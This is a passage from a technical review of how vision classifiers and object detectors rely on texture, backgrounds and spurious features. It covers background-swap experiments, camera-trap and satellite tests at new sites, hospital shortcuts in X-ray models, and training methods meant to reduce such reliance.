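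Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the conflict test. Style transfer copies more than texture, so an image of a boat in "chair texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline from chairs. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so the texture's class covers a larger area, and networks add up evidence from all positions. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

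They also argued that a conflict shows which cue wins, not how much a network needs that cue in ordinary photographs. To measure need, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs. Cutting an image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares destroys the overall shape, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as wheels. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, with class names in place of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

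| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT, a transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with less texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts.

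The two treatments were not equally strong, though. By the researchers' measures, a filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the texture information in the images, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy more. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between squares, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these edges could themselves affect a network. The squares in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. In the earlier experiments, a ResNet-50 restricted to patches of 33×33 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. Squares of this size therefore contain enough information to recognise most objects, and some of the standard network's large drop in accuracy may come from the artificial edges.

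The dispute is partly about words, since a patch of fur with a piece of ear in it contains both texture and local shape. Neither experiment supports the idea that a standard ImageNet network recognises objects mainly by their overall outline. In both, training changed the result a great deal. ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy under the 6×6 shuffle after standard training and 62% after modern training. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% after modern training.

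What a network relies on also depends on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues found that reducing texture substantially lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on aerial photographs, and removing colour did the same on most of their medical image collections. Findings from everyday photographs may therefore not apply to a detector on a drone.

In their one test with a detector, Geirhos and colleagues used their networks as backbones for Faster R-CNN and measured mean average precision (mAP) on PASCAL VOC 2007. The backbone trained on ordinary images gave 70.7%, and the one trained only on repainted images gave 70.6%, even though it relied much more on shape. Training on both kinds of image gave 74.0%, and further training on ordinary images raised this to 75.1%. Relying more on shape is therefore not enough to improve a detector, and the gain may come from the greater variety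 of training images.

### Classifiers on swapped backgrounds

Texture and local shape at least belong to the object. To test reliance on the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish, so guessing would give 11%. For the images without objects, they covered the object's box with strips of the surrounding background. The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the nine classes and one on all of ImageNet:

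| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The second row is a control for pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Only the class of the new background changes between the second and third rows, so the 14.3-point drop for the first network measures its reliance on typical backgrounds. The drop from the original photographs is 20.7 points, but that includes the effect of pasting. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the background accounts for only 6.0 points of a 19.9-point drop. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why this network relied less on backgrounds. They tested more training images and finer classes separately,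 and each made little difference.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier output the background's class. This doesn't show how often such backgrounds occur in real photographs. Among the networks they compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on backgrounds alone and to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading.

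Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how well an object fits its background on a continuous scale instead of labeling backgrounds as matching or mismatched. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar lists tend to look alike. The researchers measured the similarity between these lists, averaged it over ten networks, and pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed. In all 35 classifiers they tested, accuracy declined as the pasted object's class became less similar to the original object's class, with a total drop of 9 to 19 percentage points. The trend remained when they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it.

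### Objects pasted into a detector's scene

R-CNN cropped the photograph before computing features, so pixels beyond the region and its narrow border could not affect the class scores. In Faster R-CNN and YOLO, those pixels can affect the scores, and only experiments can show by how much.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room, and ran Faster R-CNN on each version. The detector missed the elephant at some positions, gave it a sharply different score at others, and labelled it a chair at one. It also changed the classes or boxes of other objects in the room, or stopped detecting them, even when the elephant did not overlap them.

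Non-maximum suppression removes only overlapping boxes, so it is unlikely to explain the changes at a distance. Wide receptive fields are a more likely cause. The example shows that such failures happen, but a few chosen pictures can't establish how often, and an elephant indoors is an extreme case.

Related experiments changed other parts of the scene. According to Xiao and colleagues, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) removed objects from COCO photographs and found that networks could still predict the missing object from the objects that usually appear with it. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) cites two studies closer to detection. In one, Saha and colleagues (2020) made detections disappear by altering only the background. In the other, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) found a causal link between how often foregrounds and backgrounds occur together and how much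 detector performance drops when the images in use differ from the training images (distribution shift).

### ContextShift: five detectors on new backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues ran a much larger test of detectors, comparing Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M and three transformer detectors (Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR). For their main experiment, they took 1,079 COCO photographs with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, such as car, dog or chair. They cut out each object along its outline and pasted it onto 30 photographs of places, which made 32,370 images. To make the images look more natural, they trimmed and softened the object's edge, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% and blurred it slightly.

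They chose the 30 backgrounds to range from very unusual to very typical for the object. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often an object *o* and a type of place *p* occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

Suppose 10% of photographs contain a bicycle and 1% show a railway platform. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of photographs would show both, and the NPMI would be 0. If 0.4% show both, the NPMI is 2/7.97 = 0.25, and if 0.025% do, it is −2/11.97 = −0.17. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated the real frequencies by running another detector on about 1.8 million photographs of places. A pizza in a pizzeria scored 0.87, and a pizza in a Zen garden scored −0.18.

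With a threshold of 0.25, the new backgrounds changed the results as follows, compared with the original photographs:

| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | All boxes | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 93% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 89% |

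These percentages are relative to each detector's own errors on the original photographs. If a detector missed 10 objects in 100 before the swap, a 227% increase would mean it missed about 33 afterwards. Average precision (AP) reflects much less of the increase in missed objects. YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP although it missed more than two and a half times as many objects.

False detections fell partly because of the experiment's design. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects, so these backgrounds contained less that could be mistaken for an object than the original photographs, which were not filtered this way. The increase in missed objects is therefore more informative.

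All three transformer detectors failed in the same way as the other two. RF-DETR is the most relevant because even its backbone is a transformer, and its missed objects rose more than YOLO26M's. Replacing convolution with a transformer therefore did not remove the dependence on context in this experiment.

The researchers repeated the test on 4,952 photographs that could contain several objects, counting only one randomly chosen object in each. The number of missed objects rose for every detector, by between 24% and 72%, which was much less than in the single-object test. Single-colour backgrounds had a milder effect, with an average increase of 13% across all the labelled objects, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects than before.

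Zlotnikov and colleagues also altered objects within their own photographs. Moving an object to another place in the scene increased misses by 16% on average, while shrinking it increased them by 106% and rotating it by 94%. The researchers present all three as changes to context, but shrinking and rotating also change the object's own pixels, so moving the object, which had the smallest effect, is the cleaner test of context.

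### Missing boxes or low scores

A detector can miss an object because it gives a correct box too low a score, or because it outputs no suitable box at all. To distinguish the two, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for any output box that overlapped the true one with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 and had a score of at least 0.01. They called such a box a candidate. They divided the pasted images into five equal groups by NPMI and compared each with the original photographs:

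| Compatibility of object and background | Objects with a candidate | Score of surviving candidates |
|---|---|---|
| lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| second | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| fourth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Suppose a detector outputs a candidate for 90 of 100 objects, with an average score of 0.80. In the least compatible scenes, it would output candidates for only about 70, but their average score would still be 0.77. Someone looking only at the scores would barely notice the difference. Most of the lost objects would have no low-scoring box, so lowering the threshold would recover only some of them.

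Zlotnikov and colleagues interpret this as a failure to form candidates rather than a loss of confidence, but their measurement does not fully separate the two. Their candidates are the detector's final outputs, not the internal proposals of a detector such as Faster R-CNN. If the first stage proposed the right region and the second stage scored it at 0.005, the object would count as having no candidate. The average score also includes only objects that had a candidate both before and after the swap, which excludes the objects most affected. The result is the same for someone using the detector, but an engineer trying to fix it would need to know which stage failed.

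Bersch and colleagues examined a similar question in ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier, by calculating which class each patch of the image indicated. As backgrounds became less similar to the object's class, the model made more errors, and in most of these additional errors few patches indicated the object. In a smaller group of errors, many patches indicated the object but the model chose another class, although the correct class was nearly always among its top five. They did not test convolutional networks this way, so it remains open whether those fail in the same way.

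### Why typical scenes also cause misses

Across the five groups, detectors did best when the object and background occurred together about as often as chance would predict, and worse when the scene was highly typical of the object.

To check that pasting did not create this pattern, Zlotnikov and colleagues analysed unaltered COCO photographs. They used a classifier to label the type of place in each photograph, then sorted 36,335 objects into five groups by how compatible they were with that place. Detectors again did best on the middle group. Compared with that group, they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible group and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible one. This supports the earlier result, but it isn't a controlled experiment, so the differences may partly reflect other factors, such as objects in unusual places being smaller or partly hidden.

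Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, sizes and positions for an object in its usual surroundings, and that pasted objects fall outside this range. This cannot easily explain the same pattern in unaltered photographs, where the lighting and position are real. Crowding might explain it there, since the usual places for chairs or cups often contain many small, overlapping ones. But crowding cannot explain the decline in the pasted images, whose backgrounds had no detectable objects, so the two declines may have different causes.

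The pattern also depends on how researchers measure compatibility. When Zlotnikov and colleagues used the raw frequency with which objects and places occur together, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, with no clear decline in typical scenes. On average, Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR still missed about 20% more objects, but the other three detectors missed 2% to 15% fewer. A deliberately meaningless measure based on the spelling of the names gave increases of 40% to 126%. The detectors produced fewer boxes overall under every measure. The range of 90% to 227% therefore comes from one way of choosing and averaging backgrounds and should not be read as a fixed property of these detectors.

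Bersch and colleagues' classifiers showed a steady decline instead of a peak in the middle. They used a different scale, which measures how similar two classes look to a classifier. A surfboard and a wave often occur together but look nothing alike, so the two scales would rank that pair differently. Bersch and colleagues also obtained differently shaped curves when they measured distance by the meanings of class names. A result for one definition of "unusual background" may therefore not hold for another.

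### The retraining trial

If detectors depend on context because of their training images, training them on objects in unfamiliar surroundings should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this with YOLO26M. They retrained it on the 118,000 COCO training images, then repeated the training several times with about 11,000 altered images added. Each repeat used one kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds, rotated objects or backgrounds of random noise. They tested all versions on 990 unaltered photographs held out from training.

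Every version with altered images did better than the plain one. Swapping backgrounds raised AP from 0.877 to 0.899 and reduced missed objects by 18%. With noise backgrounds, AP was 0.904 and there were 22% fewer misses than in the plain version. The drop in misses is not separate evidence of improvement, because AP and missed objects per image add up to exactly 1 for every version.

The total number of boxes rose by 36% with swapped backgrounds, far more than the recovered objects can account for. The results for these photographs do not include false detections, so some of the improvement may have come with more of them. No version was trained with 11,000 extra unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from additional training alone.

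The gain was small on images with swapped backgrounds, where the retrained baseline kept 34.6% of its AP and the version trained on such images kept 38.5%. The baseline's figure is hard to reconcile with the 93% that YOLO26M kept in the main experiment, and Zlotnikov and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They report a much larger benefit, 11.3 percentage points, for kinds of alteration the version had not been trained on. But this compares its average over four tests with the baseline's average over five, which include the swapped backgrounds, where every version did badly. Over the same four tests, the version averages 88.0% and the baseline 87.2%, a gain of 0.8 points. The trial gives a reason to run a larger one, but it does not show that retraining removes the dependence on context.

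### Pasting artefacts and frequency in use

Any experiment that pastes objects into images may end up measuring the response to the pasting itself. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this best, by cutting and pasting their control images in the same way as their test images. Zlotnikov and colleagues instead compared five blending methods, from raw cut-outs to heavy smoothing, and found that the relationship between compatibility and misses kept its general shape. The trend is therefore unlikely to come from one particular blending method, but it could still come from pasting, which all five methods involve.

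Pasted objects in their middle group lost only 3.6% of their candidates, so pasting alone probably does not explain the 22.5% loss in the least compatible scenes. But no blending method can fully separate context from physical fit. A car pasted onto a lake has the wrong shadows and reflections as well as the wrong surroundings, and Bersch and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own images.

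Even a perfect experiment would not show how often a detector fails in use, because the researchers choose the backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues covered the whole range of compatibility, while a camera at a crossing records the same street every day. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians against ordinary backgrounds and 30% against unusual ones. It misses 10.2% overall if 1% of pedestrians appear against unusual backgrounds, and 18% if 40% do. An experiment can measure the miss rate for each kind of background, but the share of unusual backgrounds has to come from images recorded where the detector will work.

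## Tests in new places and with new cameras

Researchers choose the backgrounds in a controlled experiment, but a test in a new place uses whatever backgrounds the camera records there. Researchers train a network on images from some places, then measure its accuracy on new images from those places and on images from places not used in training. They need both figures to tell whether the change of place affects accuracy. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in a new city and 28% in the original one, the task is hard in both. If it misses only 10% in the original city, something about the new city has tripled the miss rate.

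The comparison depends on how researchers divide their images into training and test sets. Many split them at random, which is reasonable only if the images are independent. A camera trap, a wildlife camera triggered by heat or motion, often takes a burst of frames about a second apart. Suppose a burst has five frames and each frame has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If one frame is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other four, all near-copies, is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%. A network can then do well on the test by recognizing the background. Splitting by place avoids this because all the images from one camera go into the same set.

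### Neighbouring buildings with the same label

Satellite images of disasters have a similar problem, because buildings on the same street usually suffer similar damage. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested nine models that grade damage from images taken before and after a disaster. They used xBD, a dataset that covers 19 disasters, and sorted its test buildings by how well each one matched its neighbours:

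| Building | Number | Correct, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| same damage level as at least 75% of its neighbours | 43,056 | 94–96% |
| damaged, with few damaged neighbours | 704 | 50–68% |
| intact, with mostly damaged neighbours | 544 | 57–78% |
| damaged, with neighbours damaged to a different level | 694 | 38–47% |

For the second row, any damage level counted as correct. The other test buildings had mixed neighbours or none.

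The last three rows make up only 3.6% of the test buildings, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would be 96.4% accurate. A random split puts about the same small share of exceptions in the training and test sets, so a model can score high even if it judges a house by the other buildings on its street. When Guo and colleagues pasted intact buildings among heavily damaged ones, the seven models in this test labelled 73–87% of the intact buildings as damaged, so they did rely on the surrounding buildings.

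Guo and colleagues cite earlier remote-sensing studies which found that measured accuracy was too high when test samples were close to training samples. They did not compare a random split with a split by place themselves, so their figures do not show how much a random split inflates accuracy.

They also ran three of the models on İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes that was not in their training data. In İslahiye, 43% of the damaged buildings stood among intact ones, compared with 10% in xBD when floods are excluded. The three models classified 1, 22 and 23 of the 72 destroyed buildings as destroyed. On the snow-covered outskirts, they labelled between 3 and 11 of the 38 intact buildings as damaged, which the researchers attribute to the snow around the buildings. Neighbouring buildings may not explain all of these errors, since building types and light also differ in a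 new town.

### Camera traps at seen and unseen sites

Camera traps suit this kind of test because each one stays in one place and no photographer chooses the shot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote, bobcat and bird. They trained on images from even-numbered days at ten sites and tested on images from odd-numbered days at the same sites. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing. They also tested on nine other sites and used the remaining site to decide when to stop training.

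All the sites were in one region with the same species, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. The main differences were therefore in the sites themselves, including their backgrounds, lighting and cameras. The table gives the results for single frames:

| Task | Measure | Seen sites | Unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| classify the whole image | error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| classify the animal, cropped to its box | error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
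| detect, ResNet-101 backbone | mAP | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| detect, Inception-ResNet backbone | mAP | 77.6% | 71.4% |

Cropping the images to the animal halved the classification error, but the error was still more than twice as high at unseen sites as at sites used in training, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation. A crop still contains some background, and it keeps the site's lighting and the look of the camera's infrared or flash pictures.

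More images from the same sites helped little. With a quarter, half and all of the training images, accuracy on cropped animals from unseen sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at unseen sites as it did with 500 at seen sites. This factor of 20 is rough because the lines used to estimate it fitted the results for individual classes only loosely. Going from two training sites to the ten available also made little difference, although the researchers expected far more than ten to narrow the gap between seen and unseen sites.

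The error of the detector, Faster R-CNN, measured as its shortfall from a perfect mAP, grew by about 30%, while the error on whole images grew by 115%. When Beery and colleagues used only the most confident box from each burst, mAP was about 85% at both seen and unseen sites, because an animal that is hard to find in one frame is often easier in the next.

This does not show that detectors are reliable in new places. The researchers describe a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough, without mentioning the species, so the detector probably had to find animals but not name them. At the threshold needed to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of the boxes were correct, a weakness that the mAP figures don't show.

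### New countries and new seasons

Later benchmarks used many more cameras. The wildlife part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, has 129,809 training images from 243 cameras and a test set from 48 others, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). It uses macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A classifier with standard training scored 47.0 on images from cameras seen in training and 31.0 on images from new ones.

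The size of that drop is uncertain. Many species have ten or fewer test images, and some labels are wrong because they describe a whole burst of images rather than each frame. The mix of species also differs from camera to camera, so the network may have learned which animals to expect at which site. When the region changes as well, some species may be new to the network. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute the loss of accuracy in new regions to both unfamiliar backgrounds and species in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*.

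Two 2026 studies tested current models on wildlife images. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. Two were YOLO detectors trained to find and name African animals in one step. The other two used MegaDetector to find animals of any species, then a separate classifier to name them.

| Model | Found an animal | Named the species correctly |
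|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |
| SpeciesNet, two-step, worldwide | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| DeepFaune-SSA, two-step, regional | 98.4% | 90.1% |

When the YOLO models failed, they usually returned no box with a score of at least 0.25. SpeciesNet usually found the animal but named a species in only 57% of images, and 94% of those names were right. In most of the other images it gave a broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, which Fergus counted as wrong because it would not trigger an alert for buffalo.

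The comparison only partly isolates the architecture. Fergus argues that it does so because the YOLO models and DeepFaune-SSA learned from the same regional images, but MegaDetector had also learned from millions of images from many other projects. The advantage may therefore come from MegaDetector's more varied training rather than from the two-step design. Fergus also gives no matching figures for the YOLO models at their training sites, so the misses cannot all be attributed to the new countries. The misses still matter to anyone who uses these models. One Kenyan project relies on YOLO26x to open the valve of a water supply when an elephant appears, and the valve stays shut if the model misses the elephant.

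Conditions at a single site can also change enough to affect accuracy. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 546 camera traps, each followed for at least six months. Before any training on the sites, BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognising species, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 traps but reached only 50–80% at another 162.

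The researchers then retrained the model on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period. Across the 20 traps with listed results, ordinary retraining reduced average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute this mainly to some species having very few images and to changes in both the animals and the vegetation between periods. The study covers only animals that MegaDetector had already found with a score above 0.8, so it doesn't show how often a detector would miss animals.

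### Hospitals, and a cue that comes with the place

The hospital an image comes from can be a spurious feature, even when all the images are sharp and correctly labelled. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. The first treats many severe cases, and 400 of its images show pneumonia, compared with 20 at the second. A network that recognised only the hospital, and labelled every image from the first "pneumonia" and every image from the second "healthy", would be right in 1,380 of the 2,000 cases (400 + 980), or 69%.

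Medical studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The network that recognises only the hospital would reach 0.79 on the combined images, but 0.5 on images from either hospital alone or from a third one.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this risk with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. They trained convolutional classifiers on different combinations of hospitals and found that the classifiers often performed worse on X-rays from outside those hospitals than on new ones from inside them. They also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, which it did almost without error. Any network trained on the combined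 images could therefore have used the hospital as a cue, although this result alone does not prove that the pneumonia classifier did.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that systems which appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they used explanation methods together with generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of an image. If the changes that turn a "negative" X-ray into a "positive" one lie outside the lungs, the classifier probably uses something other than the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text printed on the image among the cues that such models have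 learned.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at a new hospital does not rule out a spurious feature. If the new hospital also photographs its sickest patients lying down, a network that relies on position will pass the test there. Stable accuracy therefore shows only that whatever the network uses still works at that hospital, though a drop would reveal a problem.

These studies concern classifiers, but a spurious feature can get into a detector's training data in the same way. If most images with cyclists come from one city's cameras and most images without cyclists come from another's, the look of an image predicts whether it contains a cyclist.

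In the most famous story of this kind, an army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it seemed to work until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story. They disagree about details such as the weather and the army, and Branwen could not trace them to a documented experiment. Nobody can examine the network, the photographs or the test, so the story is not evidence. The X-ray studies show the same mechanism with data that other researchers can check.

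### Road scenes and general detectors

General detectors also lose accuracy when the style of the images changes. COCO-O, a benchmark published in 2023, contains COCO's object classes in sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather. Faster R-CNN lost more than half of its average precision on these images. However, a cartoon dog differs from a photographed one in the animal's own shape and texture, so most of COCO-O tests how well detectors handle objects that look unusual more than how much they rely on the background.

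Accuracy can also differ between groups of people on the same roads. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs in which they had labelled people's age, gender and skin tone. Their 2023 preprint reported that the detectors missed children more often than adults, but its title emphasised a higher risk for people with dark skin. The published version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, keeps the result for children but no longer presents skin tone as a main finding, so it matters which version is cited for a gap by skin tone.

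The gap in detection between children and adults has several possible causes. Children are smaller, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance, and they may be rarer in the training images. To separate these two causes, researchers would have to compare children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height in the image.

In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) review research on adapting detectors to new conditions and object that most of it reports only mAP, which doesn't show which part of the detector failed. Suppose two detectors each find 60 of 100 pedestrians in a new city. One proposes boxes for only 60 people and classifies all of them correctly, while the other proposes boxes for all 100 but classifies 40 as background. Retraining the classifier could help the second detector but not the first, whose classifier never receives boxes for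 the other 40 people.

They recommend measuring the stages separately by reporting the share of objects that have a proposed box, the accuracy of the classes when the detector receives the true boxes, and the position error of correct detections. They also recommend checking whether the scores remain calibrated, since they often become miscalibrated in new conditions.

Many studies use popular benchmarks that train on computer-generated streets and test on real ones, where the main difference is the appearance of the images. Deshmukh and colleagues also conclude in their review that gains on these tests often don't carry over to tests between two real cities, where the number of pedestrians, the size of objects in the image and the layout of the streets can change as well. They suspect that many methods improve classification but make box positions less accurate. Because so few studies report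 the stages separately, they present this only as what better measurements would probably show.

### Different causes of the same drop

Suppose a detector misses more pedestrians at a new crossing than at the old ones. It may have relied on a type of kerb that is absent there, which would make the kerb a spurious feature. The training images may have included nobody with an umbrella, and this crossing is in a rainy town. Or the new camera may blur anything that moves at night. All three produce the same drop, but each calls for a different check:

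| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| spurious feature | put the new pedestrians on the old background | misses fall |
| missing kind of example | compare people with and without umbrellas at the same crossing | misses concentrate on umbrellas |
| image quality | blur images from the old crossings to match the new camera | misses rise at the old crossings too |

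Adding training images from the new crossing might reduce the misses in all three cases, so a successful retraining would not identify the cause.

The causes can also occur together. Guo and colleagues trained a model on crops that contained only the building and a thin rim around it, so the model could no longer use the neighbourhood as a shortcut. Moving a building to a different neighbourhood then made almost no difference, and the model labelled only 4–5% of intact buildings as damaged when they stood among damaged ones. But it still missed 38–46% of the destroyed buildings that stood alone, at least six times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed areas. They suggest that isolated damage is rare in the training images and may look different from the debris of a whole destroyed street.

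The surrounding scene can also be a valid feature. In xBD, the definition of flood damage includes water around the building, so a model that ignored the surroundings would often give the wrong label. When the model received only the building, macro-F1 fell by 0.09 on floods and by 0.01 on other disasters.

Image quality can become a spurious feature. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that respond to a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can tell COVID-19 images from the others in a dataset, its cue predicts the diagnosis there. This happened in COVIDx, an open collection of chest X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A network trained on COVIDx could therefore misclassify images from a new X-ray machine because they are sharper, even if every sign of disease is still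 visible.

Detectors can also make more errors on poor images when the place is unfamiliar. Beery and colleagues found that their detectors often failed on animals that were small, dimly lit, blurred or camouflaged. They inferred from the gap between familiar and new sites on single frames that the detectors handled such images better at the sites used for training. A test of blur or darkness at familiar sites could therefore underestimate how many animals the same detector would miss under those conditions at a new site.

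## Trials of training methods meant to correct the features

Researchers have tried to reduce reliance on spurious features by changing the training images, the loss, the network's layers and the amount of pretraining. A trial of such a method needs to measure accuracy both on images where the spurious feature misleads and on ordinary images, because a gain on the first often comes with a loss on the second. Most trials used classifiers, so the size of the gain in a detector is usually unknown.

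Many of these trials used the Waterbirds dataset, whose training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst out of these four.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Copy-paste augmentation cuts labelled objects out of some training images and pastes them into others. It supplies more examples, but it reduces reliance on the background only if it breaks the link between object and scene. In the earlier vehicle example, 950 of the 1,000 vehicle images show a road, and so do 50 of the 1,000 images without a vehicle. The table shows how well the road predicts a vehicle after different kinds of pasting:

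| Training images | Share with a vehicle, among images with a road | Share with a vehicle, among images without |
|---|---|---|
| original 2,000 | 95% | 5% |
| plus 1,000 vehicles pasted onto roads | 97.5% | 5% |
| plus 1,000 vehicles pasted, half of them onto roads | 97% | 37% |
| all objects moved to random backgrounds | 50% | 50% |

Pasting vehicles onto roads leaves the link between vehicles and roads intact. Pasting them anywhere teaches the network that vehicles can be off the road, but a road still predicts a vehicle, because none of the new images shows an empty road. If only vehicles are pasted, the edges left by cutting them out also become a spurious feature. Moving every object, whatever its class, avoids both problems. A detector has less trouble with empty roads, since many of its background candidates already show them.

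Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated this last kind of pasting for classifiers. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in some of the images (287 for Waterbirds). A network trained on these marks separates object from background in the remaining images, and a generative model fills the hole left in each background. While the classifier trains, the software resizes, shifts and rotates each object and pastes it onto a random background, drawn equally often from each class's images.

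For their hardest test on Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 training images in which the background did not match the bird. Background swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% with standard training to 92.2%, and overall accuracy on the test images from 68.4% to 95.1%. On a synthetic set of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four kinds of surroundings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the easiest version of a dog-breed dataset, where a tenth of the training images already had a background that did not match the breed, swapping gave 88.9% and standard training 89.1%.

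The quality of the filled-in background mattered little. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points. Marking too few squares as object hurt results far more than marking too many, probably because pieces of the bird then stayed in the background and appeared behind birds of the other class.

Other ways of mixing images can make results worse. Roder and Schweighofer also combined random colour changes with mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Worst-group accuracy without exceptions fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. CutMix weights each image's label by the area that image fills, even if the pasted rectangle shows only background, so a strip of water still counts towards "waterbird". The researchers suspect that these methods strengthen reliance on the background, but they did not separate the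 effects of the three.

In the closest trial with a detector, Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on images with swapped backgrounds. The retrained model missed fewer objects in ordinary photographs, but the comparison had no control for the extra training.

### Changing the loss

Training only on random backgrounds has a clear cost. Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, compared classifiers on the nine-class photographs that Xiao and colleagues had used for their background tests:

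| Training | Ordinary photographs | Random backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 96.0% | 73.4% | 42.9% |
| random backgrounds only | 88.4% | 86.7% | 12.8% |
| CLAD | 95.9% | 87.5% | 31.3% |

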